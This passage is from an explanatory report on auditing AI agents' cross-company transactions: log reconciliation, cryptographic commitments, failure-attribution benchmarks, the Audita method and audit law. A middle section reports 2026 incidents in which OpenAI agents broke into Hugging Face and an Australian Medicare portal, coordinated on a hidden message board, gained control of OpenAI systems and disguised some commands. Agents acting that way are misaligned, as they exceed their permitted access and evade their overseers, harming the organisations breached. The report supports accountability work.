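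The messages give a good estimate of how far apart the two systems' clocks were, because no message can arrive before it is sent. Suppose the buyer's system logs sending a message at 10:00:00. The supplier's system logs receiving it at 10:00:05 and sending a reply at 10:00:06, and the buyer's system logs receiving that reply at 10:00:03. The first message shows that the supplier's clock was at most five seconds ahead, and the reply shows that it was at least three seconds ahead.

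If neither clock drifted, an acceptance that the supplier logged at 15:30:01 took place between 15:29:56 and 15:29:58 by the buyer's clock. A cut at 15:29:50 therefore came before the acceptance, but the auditor cannot tell whether a cut at 15:29:57 came before or after it.

The gap in the server purchase is more than a day, so ordinary clock error doesn't matter. A false timestamp would still matter, and the auditor can detect one only with outside evidence, such as the log hashes the two agents exchanged in their signed messages.

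Identifiers also get lost. A security gateway may remove headers it does not recognise, an old order system may have no field for the identifiers, or an agent may restart and open a new trace halfway through a negotiation. Ordinary code should copy the identifiers, since a language model may miscopy one.

The parent links can reveal some of these losses. If the acceptance lists int-2 as its parent and neither company can produce int-2, the auditor knows that a record is missing. If the trace identifier is missing, the auditor can look for the message's hash in a counterparty receipt, then for an order number, and finally for a record with the same companies and amount at about the same time. The last method is the least reliable, because a buyer that orders two identical $14,000 racks in one afternoon creates two records that fit equally well.

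### Reconciling the records

Auditors can reconcile agents' records the way accountants reconcile a company's books with its bank statements, by pairing the entries and investigating any left unpaired.

1. *Fix the two sets.* The auditor chooses the period and the kinds of event. Each company hands over a hash of its complete set before it sees the other's, so that neither can adjust its records to fit.
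2. *Clean the records.* The verifier checks the signatures, converts times and numbers to a common form, and removes duplicates caused by retries.
3. *Match.* The software pairs records by trace and event identifier. It tries the weaker methods on the remainder and notes which method produced each match.
4. *Compare hashes.* Each company hashes the agreed fields of its record. If the two hashes are the same, the auditor need not open either record. If they differ, the auditor opens that pair and finds the field responsible.
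5. *Classify.* Each event is agreed, conflicting or recorded by one side only.
6. *Ask for receipts.* For every event that is not agreed, each company may produce whatever the other one signed.

In this invented example, the buyer and the supplier reconcile a year's trade, and their records together contain 10,000 distinct transactions. The software pairs 9,520 of them by identifier and another 260 by weaker methods. In 80 of those 9,780 pairs, the two records disagree.

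| Class | Transactions | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 9,700 | Both companies recorded the same terms, so neither can plausibly deny them later |
| Conflicting | 80 | At least one record is wrong, or the match is; a counterparty's signature on one version can show which terms it accepted |
| Buyer's records only | 130 | The supplier lost, withheld or never received the message, or the buyer invented it |
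| Supplier's records only | 90 | The same, with the roles reversed |

Signed receipts can show which company is at fault for some records in the last two classes. If the buyer holds the supplier's signed receipts for 45 of its 130 unmatched records, the supplier received those messages but has lost or withheld its records of them. For the other 85, the auditor cannot say which company is at fault. A signed acceptance is stronger evidence than a receipt because it proves the purchase even if the buyer has no record of it.

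Even with a 97% agreement rate, the deals that matter most in a dispute are probably among the other 300. If all the missing records come from a single hour, that suggests a system failed. If the only records missing are for deals that lost money, it suggests someone chose what to keep. Agreement also doesn't show that a deal was authorised. The $14,000 purchase would be in the agreed class because both companies recorded the same price.

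The 10,000 transactions do not include any that neither side recorded. To estimate how many items two incomplete lists both missed, statisticians who count wildlife or check a census multiply the two one-sided counts and divide by the number of matches. Here the result is 130 × 90 ÷ 9,780, or about one transaction. But the formula assumes that the two lists miss transactions independently. If the marketplace's failure wiped out both records, or the two companies agreed to leave a deal out, the true number could be far higher and the reconciliation would not reveal it.

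### Two incidents without shared identifiers

Two incidents in 2026 show how organisations join their records when they haven't prepared to. In both, agents that OpenAI was training or testing gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems rather than making a purchase, so the agents supplied no audit context.

The first victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company could not identify the model behind them. It had analysed the log with an open language model on its own machines because commercial services had blocked the attack data. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

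*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a fuller timeline that Hugging Face later published, covering about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face rebuilt these actions from the agent's own logs, then correlated them with its platform's logs. Its staff had recovered the agent's logs from an outside server while stopping the intrusion, so the company had some of the other side's records before it knew whose agent it was.

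OpenAI's technical report describes how its investigation and Hugging Face's turned out to be connected. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a test that appeared unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. When OpenAI told Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account.

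These three matches linked the two sides' records, as a shared trace identifier would have. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because the agents had found some of them on the public internet, where others could have found them too. The internal server name and shared storage account are much less likely to match by coincidence. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) reported that it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

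On 26 August, outside investigators published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI provided their two main sources. One was a copy of an improvised message board on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

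The investigators joined the two sources much as an auditor would join two companies' records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by signs of the intrusion. It later searched for the message board's location and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. To test how complete the collection was, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these recorded only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because parts of many transcripts were missing.

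The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had made some commands look like different ones, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of its systems to make deletion feasible. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the board had been altered, though they thought this unlikely.

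The published report is good evidence of how the agents behaved and coordinated, but it does not independently reconcile OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's, because the extent of the security breach was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

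In the Australian case, the organisation did not notice that the agent had entered its system. The agent was researching medical spending when it gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which cites emails tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and test runs, and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

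The email arrived 83 days after the breach. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time, and the email arrived early on 10 September. Both dates were a day earlier in the United States. Australia's prime minister gave the date of the breach as 18 June, which was the US date, so counting from then to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days.

OpenAI's email said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It also said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, and offered "supporting evidence". Services Australia read the email on 11 September and began checking whether the vulnerability was real. It did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's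 reporting.

As far as anyone had noticed when the email was sent, the access belonged to the class "recorded by one side only". OpenAI based its finding about patient records on its own logs. The portal's logs could corroborate the finding, as could the test file if it was still on the server, but organisations often delete detailed logs within months. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

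### What the linking data gives away

OpenAI and Hugging Face could have matched their records by searching for a single identifier if every message had carried an audit context. In ordinary trade, however, sending that context to another organisation can expose confidential information. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that it reveals that a workflow exists and roughly how large it is. The delegation chain also shows who took part earlier, and the parent links show how the work was organised. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it to look for targets.

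In the server purchase, the supplier can see from the delegation chain which manager granted the authority. If the buyer numbers its events in order and the supplier sees event 3 followed by event 40, the supplier can guess that the buyer logged the events in between while dealing with others, perhaps competitors. Random event numbers would prevent this. But if the buyer sends the same trace identifier to three suppliers, any two of them can still compare identifiers and discover that they are bidding for the same order.

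Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest three ways to limit the disclosure, none of which their draft specifies in detail.

When a message leaves the company, the buyer can replace the delegation chain with an **opaque identifier** and keep a record of what it stands for. The supplier sees "ref-7f3a" in place of the manager and any earlier agents. The auditor then has to trust the buyer to say whom the identifier stands for. The buyer could name a different manager after the dispute began, unless it had already given the supplier a hash that committed it to the original names.

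The buyer can also use **a separate identifier for each counterparty**, so that rival suppliers see unrelated numbers. An auditor following work across all of them then needs the list that connects the numbers. This extra step is reasonable for sealed bids but more troublesome in a long chain, such as a flight booking that passes through three companies, because any one of them could lose its part of the list.

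**Encryption to a named auditor** lets the supplier store the real identifier without being able to read it. The software must add fresh randomness each time it encrypts. Otherwise, the same identifier will always produce the same encrypted text, which the supplier can use as an identifier itself. The companies must choose the auditor before they know what the dispute is about, and anyone who steals the auditor's key can read every identifier encrypted to that auditor. The supplier can't tell whether an encrypted identifier is genuine unless the buyer attaches a proof like those used in verifiable escrow.

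### Why the hash of a price needs a secret

Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend putting hashes of sensitive content in the shared records and storing the content itself elsewhere. This protects a long conversation that nobody could guess, but someone could recover a price by hashing likely values until one matches.

A competitor can work out a hashed price by hashing every possible price and looking for a match. There are only two million prices up to $20,000 in whole cents, and a laptop that computes a million hashes a second can try them all in two seconds. Hashing the whole record helps little if the competitor can guess the other fields, such as the product and the date.

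The solution is to hash the price together with a long random secret, as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent does. With a 128-bit secret, each price has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible hashes. A machine that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all for one price. The hash still commits the buyer to the price, because the buyer cannot find another price and secret that produce the same hash.

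The buyer and the supplier need the same secret to compare hashes, so one of them can send it with the price in an encrypted message. Each record needs a new secret. If the companies used the same one all year, showing it to an auditor for one deal would let that auditor guess every other price. Both companies must also keep each secret as long as its record, since nobody can check the hash without it.

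With **selective disclosure**, each field has its own secret, so the buyer could open the spending limit and the time of the cut for an auditor without opening its notes on rival suppliers. The buyer still chooses what to open, so the companies should agree beforehand which fields an auditor may demand. If the buyer refuses to open one of those fields, the auditor can treat it as missing evidence.

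### Comparing records and limits without revealing them

Two further techniques, both well established in cryptography, would let the companies check facts about their records without revealing the records themselves. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft does not include either technique.

**Private set intersection** finds the entries that two lists have in common. It helps when identifiers are missing and neither company wants to hand over its whole log, which also covers its dealings with others. Each company hashes its entries to numbers, raises each number to a secret power and sends the results to the other company, which raises them to its own secret power. The order in which the two powers are applied doesn't change the result, so an entry that both companies hold ends up as the same number.

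For example, both companies hold a message that hashes to 3. The buyer's secret exponent is 5 and the supplier's is 7, and both companies keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23.

- The buyer calculates 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13, and sends 13. The supplier raises 13 to the 7th power and gets a remainder of 9.
- The supplier calculates 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2, and sends 2. The buyer raises 2 to the 5th power and also gets 9.

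With numbers of realistic size, neither company can recover the other's entry from what it receives. Each learns which of its own records the other also has and how many records the other submitted, but not what the other's unmatched records contain.

The method has two weaknesses for an audit. It finds only exact matches, so a deal recorded at $14,000 by one company and $14,500 by the other looks like two unrelated records. The companies can avoid this by matching identifiers first, if they have them, and then comparing contents. A dishonest company can also add invented entries to learn whether the other holds them. If both companies fix their lists in advance, as in the first step of the reconciliation, an auditor can later check for such additions.

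A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Before shipping the servers, the supplier might want proof that the $14,000 price is within the agent's limit, which the buyer wants to keep private. The buyer first publishes a commitment to the limit, which hides the number but fixes it, like a hash with a secret. This kind of commitment also permits arithmetic, so the supplier can subtract the price to get a commitment to the amount left over.

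The buyer then proves that the remainder is not negative by showing that it is a sum of different powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to a fixed size). If the limit is $20,000, the remainder is 6,000, which is 4,096 + 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 64 + 32 + 16. The proof does not reveal which powers the buyer used. If the limit is $10,000, the remainder is minus 4,000, and no such sum exists. Bulletproofs, a method from 2018, makes proofs of this type smaller than a kilobyte.

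The buyer should give such a proof only for the price it is about to accept. A supplier that could request proofs for any price would find the buyer's exact limit in about 15 requests by halving the range each time. The supplier also needs to know that the commitment is current, because a proof based on Monday's limit would still pass on Thursday, after the limit was cut.

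## Assigning responsibility from the joined evidence

Suppose the auditor has joined both companies' records of the server purchase and nothing is missing. The records show who did what and in what sequence, but several actions were each necessary for the $14,000 order. The manager asked for servers and granted a spending limit, the supplier made an offer, and the agent accepted it without checking its limit again. Nian and colleagues describe tracing who caused an outcome when several agents have delegated to one another as a largely open problem.

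### Why the order of events is not enough

Three variations on the purchase show why, to assign responsibility, an auditor needs more than a list of events and a test of whether the order would have existed without a particular act.

- *Either act was enough.* An order above the limit needs approval from finance or from operations, and both wrongly approve it. Without finance's approval, the order would still have gone ahead, and the same is true of operations. The test clears both departments.
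- *The act had no effect.* The agent first tries to accept a price of $15,000, but the marketplace rejects the message because of a formatting error. The attempt looks worse in the log than the later acceptance at $14,000, yet it didn't cause the order.
- *Nobody acted.* The agent never checked its limit on Thursday. A log lists events, so the auditor will notice a missing check only if someone had already written down that the agent must make one.

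### How often language models name the right culprit

The simplest automated method is to give a language model the log and ask who was at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test of this method. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled each log with the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

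Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the logs in several ways. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read each log all at once, and found the right step in 14.2% when it read step by step and stopped at the first mistake. No single method achieved both results. Random guessing would score about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the model was barely better than chance at finding the step.

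Newer methods do better on the same logs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards, following handoffs between agents and any recurring numbers or names. The judge then receives these linked steps in detail and the rest in outline. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the method identified the right agent in 69.6% of cases and the right step in 46.2%. The same model scored 65.8% and 28.3% when given whole logs.

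The judge also had the correct answer to each task, which an auditor in a commercial dispute will rarely have. Luo and colleagues tested other models without the answers on longer logs, which averaged 156 steps, and the best method found the exact step in only 23.6% of cases. A negotiation that lasts several days could easily produce a log that long.

Some much higher scores come from artificial failures. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small classifier that found the exact step in 90.9% of cases on a benchmark called Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that this benchmark was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping those that then failed, so every failure has one planted cause. On failures that arose naturally, the same method scored 27.1%. When Duan and colleagues tested it on planted errors in agent frameworks that it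 had not seen in training, it scored 49.0%, while always blaming the last step would have scored 49.4%. Auditors face much the same problem when they examine an unfamiliar supplier's agent.

These benchmarks also mark one decisive error in each run. *CatchBench* (2026) cautions that a failed run may contain other poor steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for treating attribution as a rigid labelling task and introduces one that allows for several expert views of the same failure. In a dispute between two companies, both may be at fault, or neither. A language-model judge can suggest where the auditor should look first, but it is not accurate enough to decide the case.

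### How Audita grades responsibility

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a seven-step method that can hold several participants responsible, or none. The preprint describes a working prototype designed mainly for robots that take orders from language models, but Du and Chen expect the method to work for commercial transactions too.

1. *Record the reasons.* Each message contains its author, its content, references to the earlier messages that prompted it, the effect the author intends, and a signature. The system rejects any command without references and seals the messages in a tamper-evident log. The auditor can therefore read each author's stated reasons instead of inferring them, as Luo and colleagues' method has to.
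2. *Define the outcome.* The auditor states the outcome as a condition that is either true or false, such as "the supplier has recorded an order for $14,000". The software follows the references back from that outcome. It also adds any required act that nobody performed, using a register of duties.
3. *Check that each act had an effect.* The software discards an act if its intended effect never happened or never reached the outcome. This removes the rejected attempt at $15,000.
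4. *Test what would have prevented the outcome.* The software looks for the smallest sets of acts whose removal would have prevented it. For an omission, it inserts the missing act instead.
5. *Grade each cause.* The grade depends on how many things the test had to change or hold fixed.
6. *Run the events again.* The software repeats the events with the cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a margin set in advance.
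7. *Give a verdict.* The verdict covers duty, breach, causation and harm, the four parts of negligence in law. It states what each participant had to do, whether it failed to do it, whether the failure made a difference, and what the outcome cost.

The grade in the fifth step is

grade = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is the set of acts that the test changes, W is the set of other facts that it holds as they really were, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. If removing one act would have prevented the order, X has one item, W is empty and the grade is 1. In the case of the two approvals, only removing both would have prevented the order, so X has two items and each department gets a grade of ½.

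W matters when removing one act would have triggered a substitute. Suppose the buyer has a backup agent that accepts any offer the main agent fails to accept. The main agent accepts, so the backup does nothing. If the main agent had not accepted, the backup would have, so the main agent seems to have made no difference. The test therefore holds the backup's inaction fixed. Removing the main agent's acceptance now prevents the order, and the grade is 1 / (1 + 1) = ½. W was always empty in the types of accident that Du and Chen simulated, so their simulations provide little evidence of how well this part works.

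A participant's grade is the highest grade given to any of its acts or omissions. Grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1, so an auditor could not use them directly to divide a loss between two companies.

### The verdict on the server purchase

Suppose the two companies have registered one duty, which requires a buying agent to check its current limit immediately before it accepts a price. The table shows Audita's method applied by hand to the $14,000 order, including the rejected attempt at $15,000.

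| Act or omission | Grade | Breach of duty | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager asks for servers and grants $20,000 | 1 | No | Involved, not culpable |
| Supplier's agent offers servers for $14,000 | 1 | No | Involved, not culpable |
| Manager cuts the limit to $10,000 | 0 | No | No effect on the order |
| Buyer's agent tries to accept $15,000 without a check | 0 | Yes | Breach without effect |
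| Buyer's agent accepts $14,000 without a check | 1 | Yes | Culpable |

The manager, the supplier and the buyer's agent all get a grade of 1, so the grades alone would not settle the dispute. Only the buyer's agent also changed the outcome by breaching a duty. It would have refused the offer if it had checked and obeyed its limit.

The cut gets a grade of 0 because the order would have existed with or without it. The grade depends on how the auditor defines the outcome. If the outcome were "an order above the current limit", the cut would be a cause with a grade of 1, since without it the order would have been within the limit. The finding on fault would stay the same because the manager breached no duty.

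Du and Chen intend such verdicts to inform human and legal judgment. Whether the buyer must pay for the servers still depends on the contract and the law.

### How well the method performed

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that had to combine the solvers' answers according to a stated rule, and a verifier. They injected faults into three sets of 480 cases and measured each method's responsibility error, the total difference between the grades it reported and the correct ones. Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge.

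The judge was almost certain to do badly because it could name only one culprit, while 138 of the 145 failures had joint causes under Du and Chen's correct grades, which take the aggregator's duty into account. Shapley values are a fairer comparison for Audita. This method from game theory averages the difference each participant makes across all the orders in which they could join. Its error was 0.223, and it beat Audita (0.041 against 0.111) when the agents used the weakest of three models. Without its duty rules, Audita's error rose to 0.408. Most of Audita's advantage over the judge therefore came from rules that Du and Chen had also used to define the correct grades.

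The second set of tests used a simulated robot facility, with accidents based partly on 42 public accident records. In 11 of the real accidents, someone had omitted a required safeguard. None of the real accidents involved two acts that would each have been enough to cause it, so the hardest case for the simple test may be rare, at least among industrial robots. For the main types of simulated accident, Audita's grades exactly matched the correct ones, which separate code had calculated from the same definitions. This shows that the software follows the definitions, but not that the definitions are right.

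In 300 of the accidents that had no culprit, Audita never blamed anyone, whereas language-model judges always named somebody, even though their instructions offered "none" as an answer. Audita's result follows from its design, because an outside event caused the harm and no participant's message led to it. The judges' result is more worrying, because a judge like these might well blame one of the two agents if a storm delayed a delivery of servers.

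The judges also struggled with omissions. In 74 further accidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had issued a required stop command. Audita blamed only the participant that should have issued it. The judges blamed an innocent participant in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the list of candidates included the participant that had failed to act. The human labels in Who&When may also overlook omissions. According to Du and Chen, in 58.7% of its logs an agent responsible for checking or coordinating the others stayed silent through the decisive error, and the label names a different agent.

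### Attacks on the evidence

Du and Chen added the same forged messages to signed records and to copies without signatures. In all 450 tests, the forgeries framed an innocent participant on the unsigned copies but framed nobody on the signed records, because Audita ignores any message with an invalid signature. The forger in these tests did not have the other participants' keys.

If somebody deletes a message after the log has sealed it, the software can detect that it is missing and identify who wrote it, and it reports a range instead of a single grade. In the case of the two approvals, deleting the one from operations would change finance's grade from ½ to a range of ½ to 1, because the remaining evidence would not rule out finance as the only cause. The range contained the correct grade in all 450 deletion tests.

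A company can also frame its counterparty without forging or deleting anything. The buyer could program its agent to overspend only after receiving the supplier's routine price list, and to cite the list as its reason. The agent would not have overspent without the price list, so the supplier becomes a genuine cause with a grade of 1. Du and Chen ran 600 trials of attacks that use a participant's own signed conduct against it. The innocent participant became a cause in every trial, but Audita never found it culpable because it had breached no duty. Audita also identified the attacker each time by comparing its behaviour with a declared standard. The companies can register this standard before they trade, or the auditor can declare and disclose one during the investigation.

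### Conditions that a real dispute may not meet

All of this evidence comes from simulations and laboratory pipelines. Du and Chen have not tested Audita on physical robots or production systems, and several of its requirements would be hard to meet in a commercial dispute.

**Exact replay** of a language model requires the original model and settings, as it would in PeerReview. Audita also requires the computer to process requests one at a time, because processing several together changes the rounding. An auditor of the server purchase would need all this for both companies' agents, and a supplier might refuse to let an outsider run its negotiating agent.

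If exact replay is impossible, Audita repeats the events many times with and without the suspected cause. With 100 runs of each version and at most a 5% chance of a false accusation, Du and Chen's formula would require the measured fall in risk to exceed the chosen margin by about 30 percentage points, so Audita would probably not report a cause that made only a modest difference.

Complete recording matters because the software can grade only what passed through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, the software could not detect 15.7% of the responsibility. Audita did not blame anyone wrongly in those 1,200 trials, but it missed part of what some participants had done. For example, a supplier that ignored an unrecorded phone call about the lower limit would escape blame.

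Ordinary logs lack the signatures, references and replay that Audita relies on. Du and Chen therefore tested a reduced version on the Who&When logs and compared it with language-model judges that used the same model. It named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judges, and the right step in 32.1%, compared with 25.5% to 33.7%. Companies that keep only ordinary logs would gain little from using Audita after a dispute had begun.

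Long disputes also take much longer to analyse. Each additional candidate cause roughly doubles the computing time, which was about one second for eight candidates and 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 24 candidates would take about 18 hours. In a negotiation with hundreds of messages, the auditor would probably have to narrow the question first.

### Why some errors leave no proof of fault

Even a complete record and a perfect replay would leave one limit in place. Suppose the buyer's agent does everything its rules require. It checks its limit, which is still $20,000, compares three quotes and pays $14,000 for servers that turn out to be unsuitable. People might reasonably want two things from the auditor's standard of fault:

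- It should never find an agent culpable if the agent followed its rules.
- It should find every agent culpable whose wrong decision caused harm.

The first demand requires the auditor to clear this agent, and the second to find it culpable. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can meet both demands if agents that follow their rules sometimes make honest mistakes. They also show that, for tasks with a correct answer, an auditor using a standard that never convicts a rule-following agent could catch every harmful error only if the standard let the auditor work out the correct answer from the record. The audit would then be at least as hard as the original task. The theorem applies to both human and software auditors.

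An auditor can sometimes establish that the agent made a mistake by checking outside the record, for example by asking an independent engineer whether the servers suit the buyer's needs. The companies would still have to decide whether an honest mistake counts as fault. Du and Chen, following the law of negligence, think it should not. If an auditor using their standard clears an agent, the buyer learns that the agent kept to its rules, but may still want to change them before the next purchase.

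### Who decides what each agent had to do

Audita's verdict depends heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen changed only the declared standard in their simulated incidents, the causes and grades stayed the same, but the findings on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

In the server purchase, for example, the buyer might argue that a supplier should confirm the current limit before recording a sale. The supplier might reply that it only needs a valid token. These positions lead to different verdicts on the same records.

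| Registered duty | Buyer's side | Supplier's side |
|---|---|---|
| The buying agent must check its limit before accepting | Culpable | Not culpable |
| The supplier must confirm the current limit before recording a sale | Not culpable | Culpable |
| Both of these duties | Culpable | Culpable |
| The agent must present an unexpired token that covers the price, and the supplier must verify it | Not culpable | Not culpable |

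In the third row, either check would have stopped the order, so each omission gets a grade of 1. In the last row, both sides did what the rule required and the unauthorised purchase still went through. The rule is at fault there, and the companies could correct it for future deals.

Du and Chen conclude that every verdict should be reported with the standard used to reach it, but they do not explain how two organisations with opposing interests would agree on a standard. The shared framework that Reid and colleagues describe for federated deployments seems the natural place to set one before trading begins, when neither company knows which rule will favour it. If the companies have not agreed on a standard, the auditor can apply each side's proposal and report where the verdicts differ. Someone with authority over both companies would then have to choose between the verdicts.

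## Who may demand an audit, and who carries it out

An auditor cannot apply any standard of fault to the server purchase until the buyer hands over the history of its spending limit. The buyer may refuse, perhaps because the history also covers purchases from the supplier's competitors. The supplier then needs some power to make the buyer comply.

### Four ways to obtain the records

| Source of the power | Evidence, and who must provide it | Speed | If a company refuses |
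|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whatever the audit clause lists, from the other company; from its subcontractors only if it has bound them too | The deadline in the clause | Breach of contract, which the other side may have to take to court |
| Marketplace or payment network | Whatever the rules list, from any member | Usually days or weeks | The member may lose the dispute, pay a fine or face suspension |
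| Regulator | Records relevant to the law it enforces, from companies under that law | The deadline in the request, or on the spot during an inspection | Fines and daily penalties |
| Court | Documents relevant to the claim, from either party and sometimes from outsiders | Months, once a lawsuit has begun | Court orders, assumptions against the company or, at worst, a lost case |

Companies can demand the most specific evidence through a contract, because they write its terms for their own trade. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to include audit rights in their contracts with technology providers that support their critical functions. These contracts must let the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator inspect the provider.

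Two companies whose agents have just met have no existing contract that provides for an audit. If they put the audit clause in the purchase contract itself, a buyer that denies agreeing to the purchase can also deny agreeing to the audit. It is safer to sign an audit agreement before the agents start negotiating.

A marketplace solves this problem because both companies accept its rules when they join. On a card network, for example, a merchant has a few weeks to send evidence when a cardholder disputes a payment, and it normally loses the money if it sends none. The network can enforce this without a court because it controls the payment. A marketplace whose members pay by invoice has less leverage, since suspension hardly hurts a buyer that does not plan to return.

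Regulators have stronger powers but use them for their own purposes. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can now order companies under its supervision to give access to AI systems and preserve documents. It can also inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. Companies that do not comply face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover. However, the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a supplier seeking payment for a rack of servers cannot expect it to collect the buyer's records for them.

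Courts settle private disputes, but slowly. In US federal courts, a party generally can't request documents until a lawsuit is under way. The other party then normally has 30 days to answer, and arguments about the scope of a request can take months. If a company loses electronic records it should have preserved, the court can order measures to repair the harm. If the company destroyed the records to keep them from the other side, the court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company. Courts in many other countries, such as Germany, order much narrower disclosure.

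### What an assurance report covers

Most companies read assurance reports on their technology suppliers and never inspect the suppliers themselves. In these reports, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. A SOC 2 report, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, covers security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. ISAE 3402 is an international standard for reports on controls that affect customers' financial statements. For both, a type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year.

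Suppose the buyer rents its procurement agent from a software vendor, which rents a language model from another company. Under the *inclusive method*, the vendor's auditor also examines the model company's controls, which requires that company's cooperation. Under the more common *carve-out method*, the vendor's audit report describes the model company's service but leaves out its controls. A reader may not notice that a clean opinion excludes those controls, and needs the model company's own report to assess them.

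These reports also assume that customers maintain some controls themselves. A report on the vendor might state that each customer must keep its agents' permissions up to date. The fault in the server purchase was in the buyer's own access system, so the vendor's report would not cover it, however careful the auditor was.

The supplier is not the vendor's customer, so it may also have no right to read the report. If the report covers the year to 30 June, it excludes a purchase in September, and the vendor can offer only a letter from its own management to cover the gap, which no auditor has checked. The auditor will also have tested samples of the controls, not this negotiation. If the two agents meet on the open web, the supplier's agent may have only seconds to find out whether any report covers the other agent.

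Good records do not guarantee a clean SOC 2 report, because the monitoring criterion requires a company to watch for anomalies and analyse them. A log that nobody reads would therefore not be enough, although Sharif states that a continuous, tamper-evident trail satisfies the criterion.

AIUC-1, a standard written specifically for AI agents, comes closer to what the supplier needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. It requires a certified company to log its AI system's processes, actions and outputs, so that people can investigate incidents, audit the system and explain its behaviour. If the buyer were certified, the supplier could infer that the buyer probably has logs, but the certificate would not entitle the supplier to see them. The logging requirement also does not ensure that those logs match the supplier's records.

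### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act turns logging into a legal duty, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. The duties come from three articles.

- The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
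- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

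Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not mention signatures, hash chains or delegation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* is a paper on high-risk systems that people and AI operate together. It argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not capture.

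None of the three articles applies yet, because the Omnibus postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

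Sharif presents the *Agent Audit Trail* draft as a way to meet these duties, but it gets several of them wrong. Sharif published a second version on 19 August 2026, more than three weeks after the Omnibus took effect, without correcting the errors.

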